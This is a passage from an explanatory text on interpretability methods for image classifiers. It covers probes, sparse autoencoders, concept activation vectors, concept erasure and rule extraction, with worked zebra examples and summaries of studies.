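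Freiesleben is still unimpressed, since even the best examples in the paper scored only about 0.3. In ResNet, the type of network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Up to 37 units matched "airplane". These results are good evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but a network could also represent a concept by many units together. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews later work that found better matches for weighted combinations of units than for single ones. Other researchers kept to single units but allowed more complicated descriptions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

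### Reading a layer with a probe

A linear probe looks for a concept in a whole layer at once. To build one for "striped", a researcher runs labelled photographs through the network and records the layer's activations *h* for each. The researcher then trains a very simple classifier on these activations, leaving the network itself unchanged:

$$p(\text{striped}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

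If a layer has two units with activations of 2 and 1, and the trained probe has weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability of "striped" is about 0.82. The weights *w* define a direction in the layer. Concept activation vectors, a method for testing how a concept affects the label, start from this direction.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes and found that they could separate categories better in deeper layers. This is expected, because the network's last layer also has to separate the categories linearly.

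A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but the classifier may not use it. If many units have lower activations in dim light, a probe could tell photographs taken at dusk from those taken at noon, even if the classifier gives both the same label. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) discusses a similar case in language, where a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another may encode the main verb's tense without using it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available and used information as well established.

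A probe's success can also come from the probe itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes the worry that a complex probe may work out features that the network never uses. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the network. A probe can also learn the wrong concept from its examples. If nearly all the striped things in the training photographs are animals, a probe for "striped" may be detecting animals instead.

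### Why one unit can have several meanings

Olah and colleagues describe a unit that activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This response to apparently unrelated things is called polysemanticity. The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer with two units has to record stripes, wheels and snow. It could record stripes as the activations (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and snow as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is then polysemantic, because it is active for both stripes and snow, but the three features can still be distinguished from the activations of both units. This fails when stripes and wheels appear together, because their activations add up to (1, 1), which looks like strong snow. If this rarely happens, the network loses little by sharing its units. A layer with hundreds of units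 has room for a great many directions that hardly interfere with one another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, warns that superposition is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic units do not prove it, because they can also appear when a network has enough units for all its features.

### Rewriting a patch as dictionary items

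A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Its trainers give it the activations from one layer of the original network, and it learns to rewrite them as a few active items from a large dictionary, where each item is a direction. Many recent image networks divide a picture into small patches and calculate a list of numbers for each. If *e* is the list for one patch, the encoder computes how active each item is:

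$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the items in those amounts:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The *W*s are tables of learned weights, the *b*s are constants, and σ is a step such as the ReLU described earlier. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

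The first term is the error in rebuilding the list. The second is a penalty for using items, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every item, and the result would be as hard to interpret as the original activations.

Suppose each patch has only three numbers and the dictionary has six items. A patch on a zebra's flank has the list (3.1, 1.8, 0.7). The encoder gives item 2 an activity of 3, item 5 an activity of 1, and the other four 0. If item 2 is the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and item 5 is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the constant is zero, the decoder returns

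$$3 \times (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 1 \times (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8) = (3.0,\ 1.8,\ 0.8)$$

The squared error is 0.02 and, with λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.04. If item 2 is active wherever there are stripes and item 5 wherever there is short fur, one could read the patch as "stripes 3, short fur 1". But the items are only numbered, and nothing in training requires them to mean anything to people.

Barez and colleagues list several problems with the method. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the items may never become active. A specific item can also be active in place of a general one. In a language model, for example, an item for words starting with "s" may stay inactive for "short" because "short" has its own item. Similarly, an item for stripes might be active for striped shirts and sofas but not for zebras. When researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting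 points, often fewer than half of the items match, although broad groups of related items are more stable. This makes it risky to treat any one dictionary as the list of concepts the network has learned.

### Testing whether the items mean anything

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how well people, or a language model standing in for them, can understand such items. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store human-interpretable concepts as directions. The researchers trained dictionaries of 12,288 items for all 27 combinations of three image networks, three photograph collections and three autoencoder designs.

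They divided each photograph into a four-by-four grid of patches, and a captioning model described the textures, shapes and colours in each patch. For each of up to 200 items per combination, they picked the ten photographs in which the item was most active. A language model received the patch captions for five of these, with the item's activity in each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote one sentence describing what the item responded to. It then used that sentence to predict the item's activity in patches from the other five photographs and five random ones, given only their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

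One item came from a dictionary trained on bird photographs. The language model labelled it "green vegetation", and the model's predictions scored 0.76. Yet the examples given to the model included a patch of blue sky with white clouds, where the item was just as active as on a leaf. A description that is only partly right can therefore get a high score. The item was also generally less active in the random photographs, which may have raised the score, since distinguishing those photographs from the others is enough to produce some correlation.

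To check the method against human judgement, the researchers recruited 21 people and kept the answers of 16, leaving out those whose explanations were missing or very vague. The participants did the same two tasks for two items, one for branches and one for water, but looked at the pictures instead of captions. They averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 photographs, the correlation between people's scores and the model's was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is encouraging but imprecise. Both items also had an obvious meaning, so the study can't show whether the score matches human judgement for confusing items, where a test is most needed.

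The captions carried useful information, since shuffling them lowered the average score in one combination from 0.35 to about zero. But average scores were low everywhere, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43.

The researchers then compared this score with measures that others use to evaluate autoencoders. One is how accurately the decoder rebuilds the activations. Another is the similarity between the two most similar items in the dictionary, which should be low if each item has its own meaning. A third, the monosemanticity score, is meant to be high when the pictures that activate an item resemble one another. The table gives each design's averages over the nine combinations.

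| Design of autoencoder | Items active per patch | Rebuilding accuracy (1 is perfect) | Similarity of closest items | Monosemanticity | Caption-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with a charge for activity | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Keeps only the most active items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Picks items one at a time | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three designs rebuild the activations well, so accuracy in rebuilding doesn't show whether people can understand the items. The last design ranks lowest on the monosemanticity score but highest on the caption-based score. Across all 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between these two scores, or between either of them and any other measure. The only three strong correlations were among measures of the dictionary's structure, and two of them contradicted the theory.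 For example, dictionaries with fewer active items tended to contain near-duplicates, although in theory their items should have very different directions.

Whether an autoencoder appears to help can depend on the measure. In the last layer of one network, the autoencoder's dictionary items scored higher than the network's own units on the caption-based measure (0.35 against 0.28) but lower on monosemanticity (0.050 against 0.060).

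Some of this disagreement may be due to how the researchers computed the scores. Their monosemanticity formula divides by the number of possible pairs of pictures, so an item that is active in only a few pictures gets a low score even if all of those pictures show zebras. The caption-based score depends on two other models. If the captioning model produces "black and white pattern" for both a zebra and a chessboard, an item that distinguishes them will look meaningless.

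Two of the designs were also hardly sparse. About 6,000 of their 12,288 items were active for a single patch, whereas Barez and colleagues report that limits of 32 to 150 are common. The results are therefore stronger evidence against judging any autoencoder by one convenient number than against well-tuned autoencoders. Klotz and colleagues instead compared items with concepts that people had annotated in advance.

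### Naming features, and linking parts to wholes

Earlier programs could name units without labelled regions. CLIP-Dissect, for example, takes the pictures that activate a unit most and uses CLIP to find the best match among 20,000 common English words. Because it compares words with whole pictures, it can name the setting instead of the feature. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on licence plates but is named "car". The paper's own program compares words with each small region instead. Thirty-two people looked at the active regions for 15 features that the two programs had named differently, and overall they preferred the new program's names.

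To learn how features of different sizes are related, Benou and Riklin Raviv also trained one dictionary on patches and another on whole images. They then learned a table of links that predicts which whole-image items will be active from the patch items. An image-level item for birds might have links to patch-level items for wings, heads and tails. To test the links, they used photographs in which people had marked the parts of 11 broad kinds of object. For each kind and each part, they picked the item that matched it best, then checked which of these items the table linked. About 90% of the links in the table were correct, and the table included about 89% of the links it should have. A method that counted how often items were active together found only 63% of those links.

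This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain items for parts and wholes that fit together as people would expect. It is weaker evidence about how the network recognises a bird, because the table of links is an extra model trained on the network's activity. The network might use wings to recognise a bird in some other way, or not use them at all.

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) start by having a language model name 25 visible concepts for each category, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To estimate where each concept appears in a picture, a program draws a small red circle at one position after another and uses CLIP to measure how well each marked picture matches the concept's name. Then, without changing the classifier, the program finds a direction in the classifier's activations for each concept, so that the concepts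 together reconstruct the activations as closely as possible.

Unlike most naming methods, this one also includes a test of whether the classifier uses the named concepts. Akash and colleagues removed the most important concepts from the rebuilt activations and measured how much the classifier's performance fell. On 500 categories of photographs, their named concepts scored 0.90 on this test, slightly below the 0.94 of the best method that leaves its concepts unnamed. The directions therefore affect the classifier's answer, but it is less certain that their names are accurate, because every direction gets a name from the list. If a classifier used a property of fur that has no name and usually occurs near the ears, the method might well report it as "pointy ears".

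### Human concepts or a mixture

López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, makes the strongest case that networks learn human categories by themselves. Researchers trained networks to recognise scenes such as kitchens and dining rooms without giving them labels for chairs or tables, yet some units became active for chairs and tables. López-Rubio concludes that these categories are present in the photographs and are not just human inventions, although the words for them are. He accepts that several units usually respond to the same category, each to a slightly different set of pictures, and that a person has to connect the category to a concept afterwards.

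The finding is important, but the conclusion goes too far. "Dining room" is already a human category, and people furnish dining rooms with chairs and photograph them so that the chairs are visible. What a network learns also depends on its task. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained on black-and-white pictures. Good performance also doesn't require units that match concepts. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, greatly reduced the number of matching units in one of their networks, while its accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% compared with 50.0%).

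Freiesleben thinks that networks learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. Networks trained for one task often do well on another after a little more training, so they must have learned something general, though people may have no word for it. A network could recognise sweaters by a typical texture that people never use, perhaps because shape is easier to see from a distance. The experiments with mislabelled photographs, in which a network learned useful patterns that people could not see, are also evidence for a mixture. Freiesleben suspects that there are many more useful non-human concepts than human ones, though he calls this speculation.

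The methods for finding concepts can't determine how large each share is, because nearly all of them look only for human concepts. Bau and colleagues could match a unit only to concepts in their collection, and a probe needs examples that someone has labelled. The language model in Chiaburu and colleagues' test writes a sentence about every item, even one that makes little sense. A low score might mean that the item mixes unrelated things, that the description is bad, or that the item picks out something consistent that has no name. Barez and colleagues count something consistent but unnamed as a concept too, and say that researchers have hardly explored such cases.

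The mixed view fits the evidence best. Some units and directions match human concepts more closely than chance would explain, including concepts that nobody labelled during training. But much of a network's activity has no good match, so the part we can name is not a complete account. In the zebra example, a well-matched "stripes" direction makes it reasonable to say that the classifier registers stripes, but not yet that it answered "zebra" because of them.

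## Changing a concept and watching the classifier's answer

If a classifier recognises zebras by their manes, its activity for stripes will still accompany the answer "zebra", just as it would if the classifier used the stripes. More matching can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers can find what Freiesleben calls a functional role only by changing the concept and checking whether the answer changes.

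To test whether a direction named "stripes" represents stripes, researchers can paint out the stripes in the photograph and record how the direction responds. To test whether the classifier depends on that direction, they can remove the direction's activity inside the network and record the label. Both results are needed to show that the classifier answered "zebra" because of the stripes, since a direction could represent stripes without affecting the label, or affect the label but represent something else.

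### The slope of the zebra score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made an early and influential start with concept activation vectors. Their main example was the effect of stripes on the label "zebra". The method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
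2. Record the activations of one layer for all of them and train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The direction at right angles to the probe's dividing line is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs in which the score would rise.

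If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations for photograph *x*, *h* for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and *v* for the direction, scaled to length 1, the third step calculates a slope:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has two units and the direction for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). In one photograph, the zebra score rises by 2 for each 1.0 of extra activation in the first unit and falls by 1 for each 1.0 in the second. The slope of the score along the "striped" direction is therefore 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. In another photograph, the two rates are 0.5 and −1, so the slope is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the slope is positive in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every positive slope were a thousand times smaller, because the method counts only the signs of the slopes.

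Even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its results differed consistently from 0.5. For zebras, "dotted" appeared to matter a great deal in one layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), but this check ruled it out. In the results that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important of the textures they compared.

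Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks whose use of each cue they could check independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. The words matched the pictures more reliably for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on pictures without words, which should cause errors in any network that relied on the word. All four had relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable words relied more on the picture. Their score followed the same pattern, which is good evidence for the method in a case where the two possible cues are very different.

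The method can also expose a mistake. One network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often rated mild cases as moderate. Its "mild" score was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease. A doctor who saw this result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

A slope describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the zebra score rises by 5 as the amount of stripes goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. In a photograph where the amount is 2, the slope is zero, although removing the stripes would lower the score by 5 and might well change the label. Conversely, the slope may be positive in every photograph even though removing the stripes would never change the label, because the animal's shape alone would always be enough for "zebra".

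The direction may also include more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes came first. If a "striped" direction also included fur, its slope would partly measure the effect of fur.

### The astronaut and the shovel

A researcher has to think of a concept before using a concept activation vector for it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where few people would think of the relevant concept. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which regions mattered, but not how they were related to a shovel.

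An earlier method, ACE, had shown that a program could find concepts without labelled examples. It cuts the pictures of a category into segments, enlarges each one to full size with a plain filling around it, groups segments that produce similar activity in the network, and treats each group as a concept. Fel and colleagues list several weaknesses: a segment can belong to only one group, the filling may itself affect the network, and the program has to throw away groups that look like stray background.

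CRAFT starts from all the pictures to which the network gives a certain label, including the wrong ones, since the aim is to explain the network and not the people who labelled the data. It takes random crops of these pictures and puts their activations into a table *A*, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce *A* when multiplied:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

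Each column of *W* is a concept, represented as a direction in the layer, and *U* contains the amount of each concept that each crop has. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, the program can only build a crop by adding concepts together. If a concept seems to mix several things, the program takes the 10% of crops that have the most of it and repeats the procedure in an earlier layer, where those things may still be separate.

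To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the label's score. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the score involves each concept. Suppose the shovel score were 4 times one concept's random number plus 1 times another's. The first concept would account for 16/17 of the variation, or 94%. Unlike a slope, this measure includes the effects of large changes and effects that appear only when two concepts change together.

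For the astronaut, the two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the kind of ski trousers people wear to clear snow. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network treated the spacesuit's legs as ski trousers because its training images probably included none like them. This explanation is convincing, and a heatmap could not have provided it. But people chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at the image crops, and nobody altered the trousers in the picture to see whether the label changed.

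Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's ranking of concepts against a ranking based on slopes, using more than 100,000 images. They removed concepts from the rebuilt activations in order of importance, and the label's score fell faster with CRAFT's ranking. They attribute this to noise in the slopes of large networks, which gets worse the further a layer is from the output.

They also checked whether each concept was coherent by showing people five crops and asking which one came from a different concept. Machine learning experts chose correctly 70% of the time and other people 61%, where guessing would give 20%. For concepts that CRAFT had split further, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the rise for experts could be due to chance.

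### Giving a bird a striped belly

Someone who suspects that a named direction responds to something else can test this by editing the photograph. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, only one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain belly becoming striped, while its pose and background stay the same. In another 2,534 pairs, one kind of object, such as an umbrella, is removed from an everyday scene. People checked every scene pair but only the bird pairs that a program had flagged as doubtful. A later sample suggested that about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs were faulty.

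The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched dictionary items to attributes that people had labelled. Their matching score is high only if an item is active for most pictures with the attribute and few without it. Suppose 80 pictures show striped bellies and an item is active for 50 pictures, 40 of them with striped bellies. Then 80% of the pictures that activate the item have the attribute, and the item is active for 50% of the pictures that have it. The score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

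They also allowed up to three items to represent an attribute together, because an autoencoder may split one concept among several items. Their procedure counts the attribute as present when any one of these items is active. This is a poor fit for their example of separate items for stripes and for the belly, because a bird with a plain belly would qualify. It works better for a concept split into varieties, with one item for striped white bellies and another for striped yellow ones.

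Next, the researchers ran the edited pairs through the network and recorded whether the matched items switched on or off:

$$\text{response score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

Suppose 100 birds change from plain to striped bellies. The items for "striped" switch on in 30 pairs and off in 5, so the first term is 0.25. The items for "plain" switch off in 20 pairs and on in 5, so the second term is −0.15. The response score is 0.40 out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where objects only disappear, the maximum is 1.

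Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 items in four autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the 32 most active items for each picture, and BatchTopK keeps the same number per picture on average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The table gives the results for CLIP. Each matching score is the original score minus that of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a large dictionary contains more items that match something by chance.

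| Design | Dictionary size with the best match to bird attributes | Response to edited birds as the dictionary grows | Response to edited scenes as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls after 512 to 1,024 items |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Rises and falls with the match | Falls after 512 to 1,024 items |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 items |
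| Matryoshka | 256 | Rises and falls with the match | Best at 2,048 items |

The problem is clearest in TopK. As its dictionary grew towards 2,048 items, the items agreed better with people's labels for birds but responded worse when a bird changed. In the scenes, agreement with the labels improved with dictionary size for every design before levelling off, and three of the four designs then lost some of their response. One item in a TopK dictionary of 2,048 suggests how this can happen. It was the best match for "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most were all connected with tennis, and one showed no ball. Such an item can match the labels well because balls and tennis often appear together, but it may stay active when an editor removes the ball.

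The pattern depends on the network. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and Matryoshka responded best to edited birds at the largest dictionary sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which is sensible advice for CLIP but not for every network.

Their response score also passed a basic test that some others failed, falling almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activity. The monosemanticity score hardly distinguished these from a trained autoencoder. It is less clear that the items respond only to the right change, because items matched to attributes that nobody had edited still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but the rate for birds seems rather high, though faulty edits may explain some of it.

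The experiment shows whether an item follows a striped belly, which is half of what an explanation requires. It did not involve labels such as "zebra" or "sparrow".

### Turning a feature up and redrawing the picture

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, approach the meaning of dictionary items from the other end. They change an item's activity and use a decoder, a network that turns activity back into pictures, to show what the change looks like. If *h* is the list of numbers for one patch of the picture, *z* the item's activity there and *w* its direction, the new list is

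$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$$

Setting γ = 1 leaves the item unchanged, γ = 0 removes it, and γ = 3 triples it. The researchers change only the patches where the item is most active.

One item was active for pictures of birds with pale tails. Judging from those pictures alone, it could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or flight. When the researchers increased the item's activation, the tail in the redrawn picture became whiter, which suggested that the item represented colour.

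To measure how much such pictures help, they asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, which of two new photographs would activate an item more. They tested 1,000 items for each combination of network and photograph collection, with five pairs of photographs per item. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one network, DINOv3; guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence about the item | Birds | Everyday photographs |
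|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Pictures where it is most active | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus redrawn pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Pictures where it is most and least active | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All of these pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding redrawn pictures to the other examples helped in seven of the eight combinations, but by at most two points. Adding pictures in which the item was inactive helped much more and needs no decoder. In all eight combinations, a written description helped less than the pictures where the item was most active, even though the same model had written the descriptions. Pictures evidently convey part of what these items respond to better than written descriptions do.

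When Gu and colleagues measured each item again after changing it, patch items had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Items that describe the whole picture, which they controlled through combinations of patch items, had done so 87.0% of the time. A decoder that has learned what birds look like might also add details that usually accompany white tails. The redrawn pictures are therefore useful clues to an item's meaning, but they are not evidence that the item affects the label.

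### Which concepts are enough?

Concept erasure directly tests how a concept affects the label. Researchers remove the concept from the network's activity, try to leave everything else unchanged, and let the rest of the network calculate the label. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) points out that erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for one another.

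Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra" whenever it detects stripes together with either a horse's shape or grassland, and a photograph contains all three. Erasing only the shape or only the grassland doesn't change the label, because the other is still there with the stripes. Erasing both does change it, so someone who only erased one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

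Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two types of set. A sufficient set keeps the label the same no matter which of the other concepts the program erases. Written out, with *C* for the whole vocabulary of concepts, *S* for the set and *E* for the erased concepts, the condition is

$$\text{label after erasing } E = \text{original label, for every } E \subseteq C \setminus S$$

A contrastive set is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the label. Sufficient and contrastive sets must both be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset also qualifies. In the example, the minimal sufficient sets are {stripes, shape} and {stripes, grassland}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {stripes} and {shape, grassland}. Sufficient sets explain why the classifier answers "zebra", while contrastive sets show what would have to be missing for it to give a different answer.

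Fully checking sufficiency is impossible for a realistic vocabulary, since 150 concepts allow about 10<sup>45</sup> combinations. The researchers instead erase every concept outside the set at once and check whether the classifier still gives the original label. This test is enough if restoring an erased concept never changes that label, as they assume. But the assumption held in 52.5% to 99.1% of their checks, depending on the classifier and the group of pictures, so their "sufficient" sets are often only probably sufficient. Their minimal contrastive sets are more reliable because the researchers prove that these don't depend on the assumption.

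The experiments tested five classifiers based on CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, some on animals and everyday objects and others on satellite images. The direction for each concept came from averaging CLIP's activity for captions that mention it, then translating between CLIP and the other networks. The experiments compared three ways of erasing a concept. One makes the activity perpendicular to the concept's direction, another rebuilds the activity from a few concepts, leaving out the one to be erased, and the third removes whatever would let a linear probe detect the concept.

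A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few applied widely. In the four groups of pictures that Canizales and colleagues discuss in most detail, at least one of five or fewer explanations applied to every picture, given the right method of erasure. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more pictures than larger sets did. No method of erasure was best in every case, and the second was unusable for VGG19 because rebuilding the activity often changed the label before the program had erased anything.

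Some explanations were sensible but showed a reliance on the setting. "Harbour" was sufficient for some ships, and "forest" for some deer. Others were absurd. CLIP's frequent explanations for satellite pictures of cropland included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". When Gemini 3 Pro sorted the concepts into relevant and irrelevant ones, many explanations contained both.

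Erasure shows that a direction matters to the label, but this doesn't establish that CLIP recognises fairies in fields. The direction's name came from captions, and the direction may also follow a colour or texture that cropland has. Testing this would require editing the pictures, as Klotz and colleagues did. The name "harbour" needs the same test, although few people would think to check a name that sounds reasonable.

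Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, avoid both the doubtful assumption and the doubtful names by working with the units just before a classifier's last layer. They limit each unit's activation to between 0 and 1. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, a program can calculate the worst that the other units could do. Suppose a zebra's lead over "horse" is

$$3a + b - c - 0.5$$

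and the three units have activations of *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1. If only *a* stays fixed, the worst case is *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, which leaves a lead of 2.7 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.2. The first unit is therefore enough to guarantee "zebra" over "horse".

Real guarantees turned out to be much longer. In a small classifier for cats, dogs and birds, even the search method that found the shortest sets, out of three tested, needed an average of 354 of the 512 units. A set is minimal if no unit can be removed without losing the guarantee, so a minimal set can still be far too long to read. The guarantee is also very strict, because the label has to stay the same for every possible combination of the other activations, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Hoarau and colleagues turn the units into a heatmap, but this loses the precision of the guarantee and still leaves the units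 unnamed.

### When a model states its own reasons

A model that handles both pictures and text can label a photograph "zebra" and generate the explanation that it did so because of the stripes. This explanation needs the same kind of test as a named direction. An experimenter can edit out the stripes, run the model again, and compare the result with that of an equally large edit to something not in the explanation, such as the hooves. If only removing the stripes changes the label, that is good reason to think the stripes mattered.

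If the label stays the same after the experimenter removes a concept, the explanation may still be true, because the model may have used the animal's shape instead. The experimenter would also have to remove the other features the model is likely to use in the concept's place, separately and together.

An explanation can also leave out a cue that the model used. Kim and colleagues' use of written words suggests a way to detect this. One could write "zebra" across a photograph of a horse and, if the label changes to "zebra", check whether the model's explanation mentions the writing. An explanation that mentioned only the animal's coat would be much like those of the shoppers who praised a pair of stockings and never mentioned its position on the table.

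## Turning a trained network into rules and logical formulas

Erasing a concept shows how it affects the classification of particular photographs. A rule such as "if it is striped and horse-shaped, it is a zebra" would cover every photograph, and a reader could apply it without a computer. Researchers were already trying to extract such rules from trained networks in the early 1990s, when networks were small and their inputs were usually named features.

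### Reading the weights or questioning the network

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted rules from the weights of trained networks. They had built the networks from biologists' rules for recognising certain sites in DNA and then trained them on examples, so the units began with known meanings. Each unit becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Their program grouped inputs with similar weights and gave every input in a group the average weight. It then dropped groups too weak to matter, readjusted the thresholds and wrote out what was left as rules.

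Suppose a "zebra" unit has a threshold of 3.5 and weights of 2.1 for stripes, 1.9 for a mane, 2.0 for hooves and 0.1 for dry grass. Any two of the animal's features add up to at least 3.9, which passes the threshold, while one feature plus the grass comes to 2.2 at most. The unit therefore follows the rule "at least two of stripes, mane and hooves", which omits the grass because it never changes the result. This translation works only if the inputs mean something and are more or less present or absent.

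Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, ignored the weights. Their program, TREPAN, puts questions to the network and grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests, that imitates the answers:

1. It takes the training examples and labels them with the network's answers, right or wrong.
2. It looks for the test that best separates these answers. A test can have the form "at least two of these three".
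3. When few examples reach a branch, it makes up new ones that satisfy all the tests leading there and gets the network to label them.
4. It next extends the branch where this promises the largest gain in agreement with the network, and stops when the tree reaches a set size or the remaining branches need no further tests.

The third step is the main advantage over growing a tree from the data alone. Ten successive yes-or-no tests can divide 1,000 examples among 1,024 branches, which leaves about one example per branch. TREPAN can generate as many more examples as it needs and use the network to label them. But some of these examples may be unlike anything in the world, such as an animal with hooves and whiskers, and the tree then has branches that only reproduce the network's answers for cases that never occur.

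### Agreement and length

The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same label:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{cases with the same label from both}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Fidelity measures how often a rule agrees with the network, not how often it is correct. If a network calls a horse in a striped blanket a zebra, a rule with perfect fidelity must make the same mistake. High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a network labels only 5% of a park's photographs "zebra", the rule "never a zebra" agrees with it 95% of the time. It is therefore worth checking agreement separately for each label, and on photographs not used in the extraction.

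Rules that match a network more closely are usually longer. For example, "striped and horse-shaped" might agree with a classifier on 900 of 1,000 photographs. Adding "or horse-shaped in dry grass, unless there is a saddle" might raise this to 940, and another hundred exceptions might raise it to 990. By then the rules would be nearly as hard to follow as the network. TREPAN's size limit lets the user decide where to stop, but the user still has to choose between fidelity and length. If Smolensky was right that concepts only approximate what a network does, some exceptions will always remain.

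### Rules about pixels

Early rule extraction could rely on inputs that already had meanings, such as the letters of a DNA sequence. Individual pixels in a photograph have no such meanings. A rule for recognizing a zebra might begin "if pixel 20,611 is brighter than 0.7 and pixel 20,614 is darker than 0.2". The rule would need a new version whenever the zebra moved, and a reader would learn nothing about zebras even from a complete set of versions.

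To get useful rules for images, one has to translate the network's activity into concepts. One can choose the concepts in advance and look for each in the network, or start from a unit and search for the concept that fits it.

### Translating activity into an ontology

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) chose the concepts in advance from an ontology, a set of concepts connected by logical definitions. Three networks each learned to recognise one type of train in simple drawings set against photographic backgrounds. Each network trained on 25,000 pictures labelled only by train type and reached about 99% accuracy.

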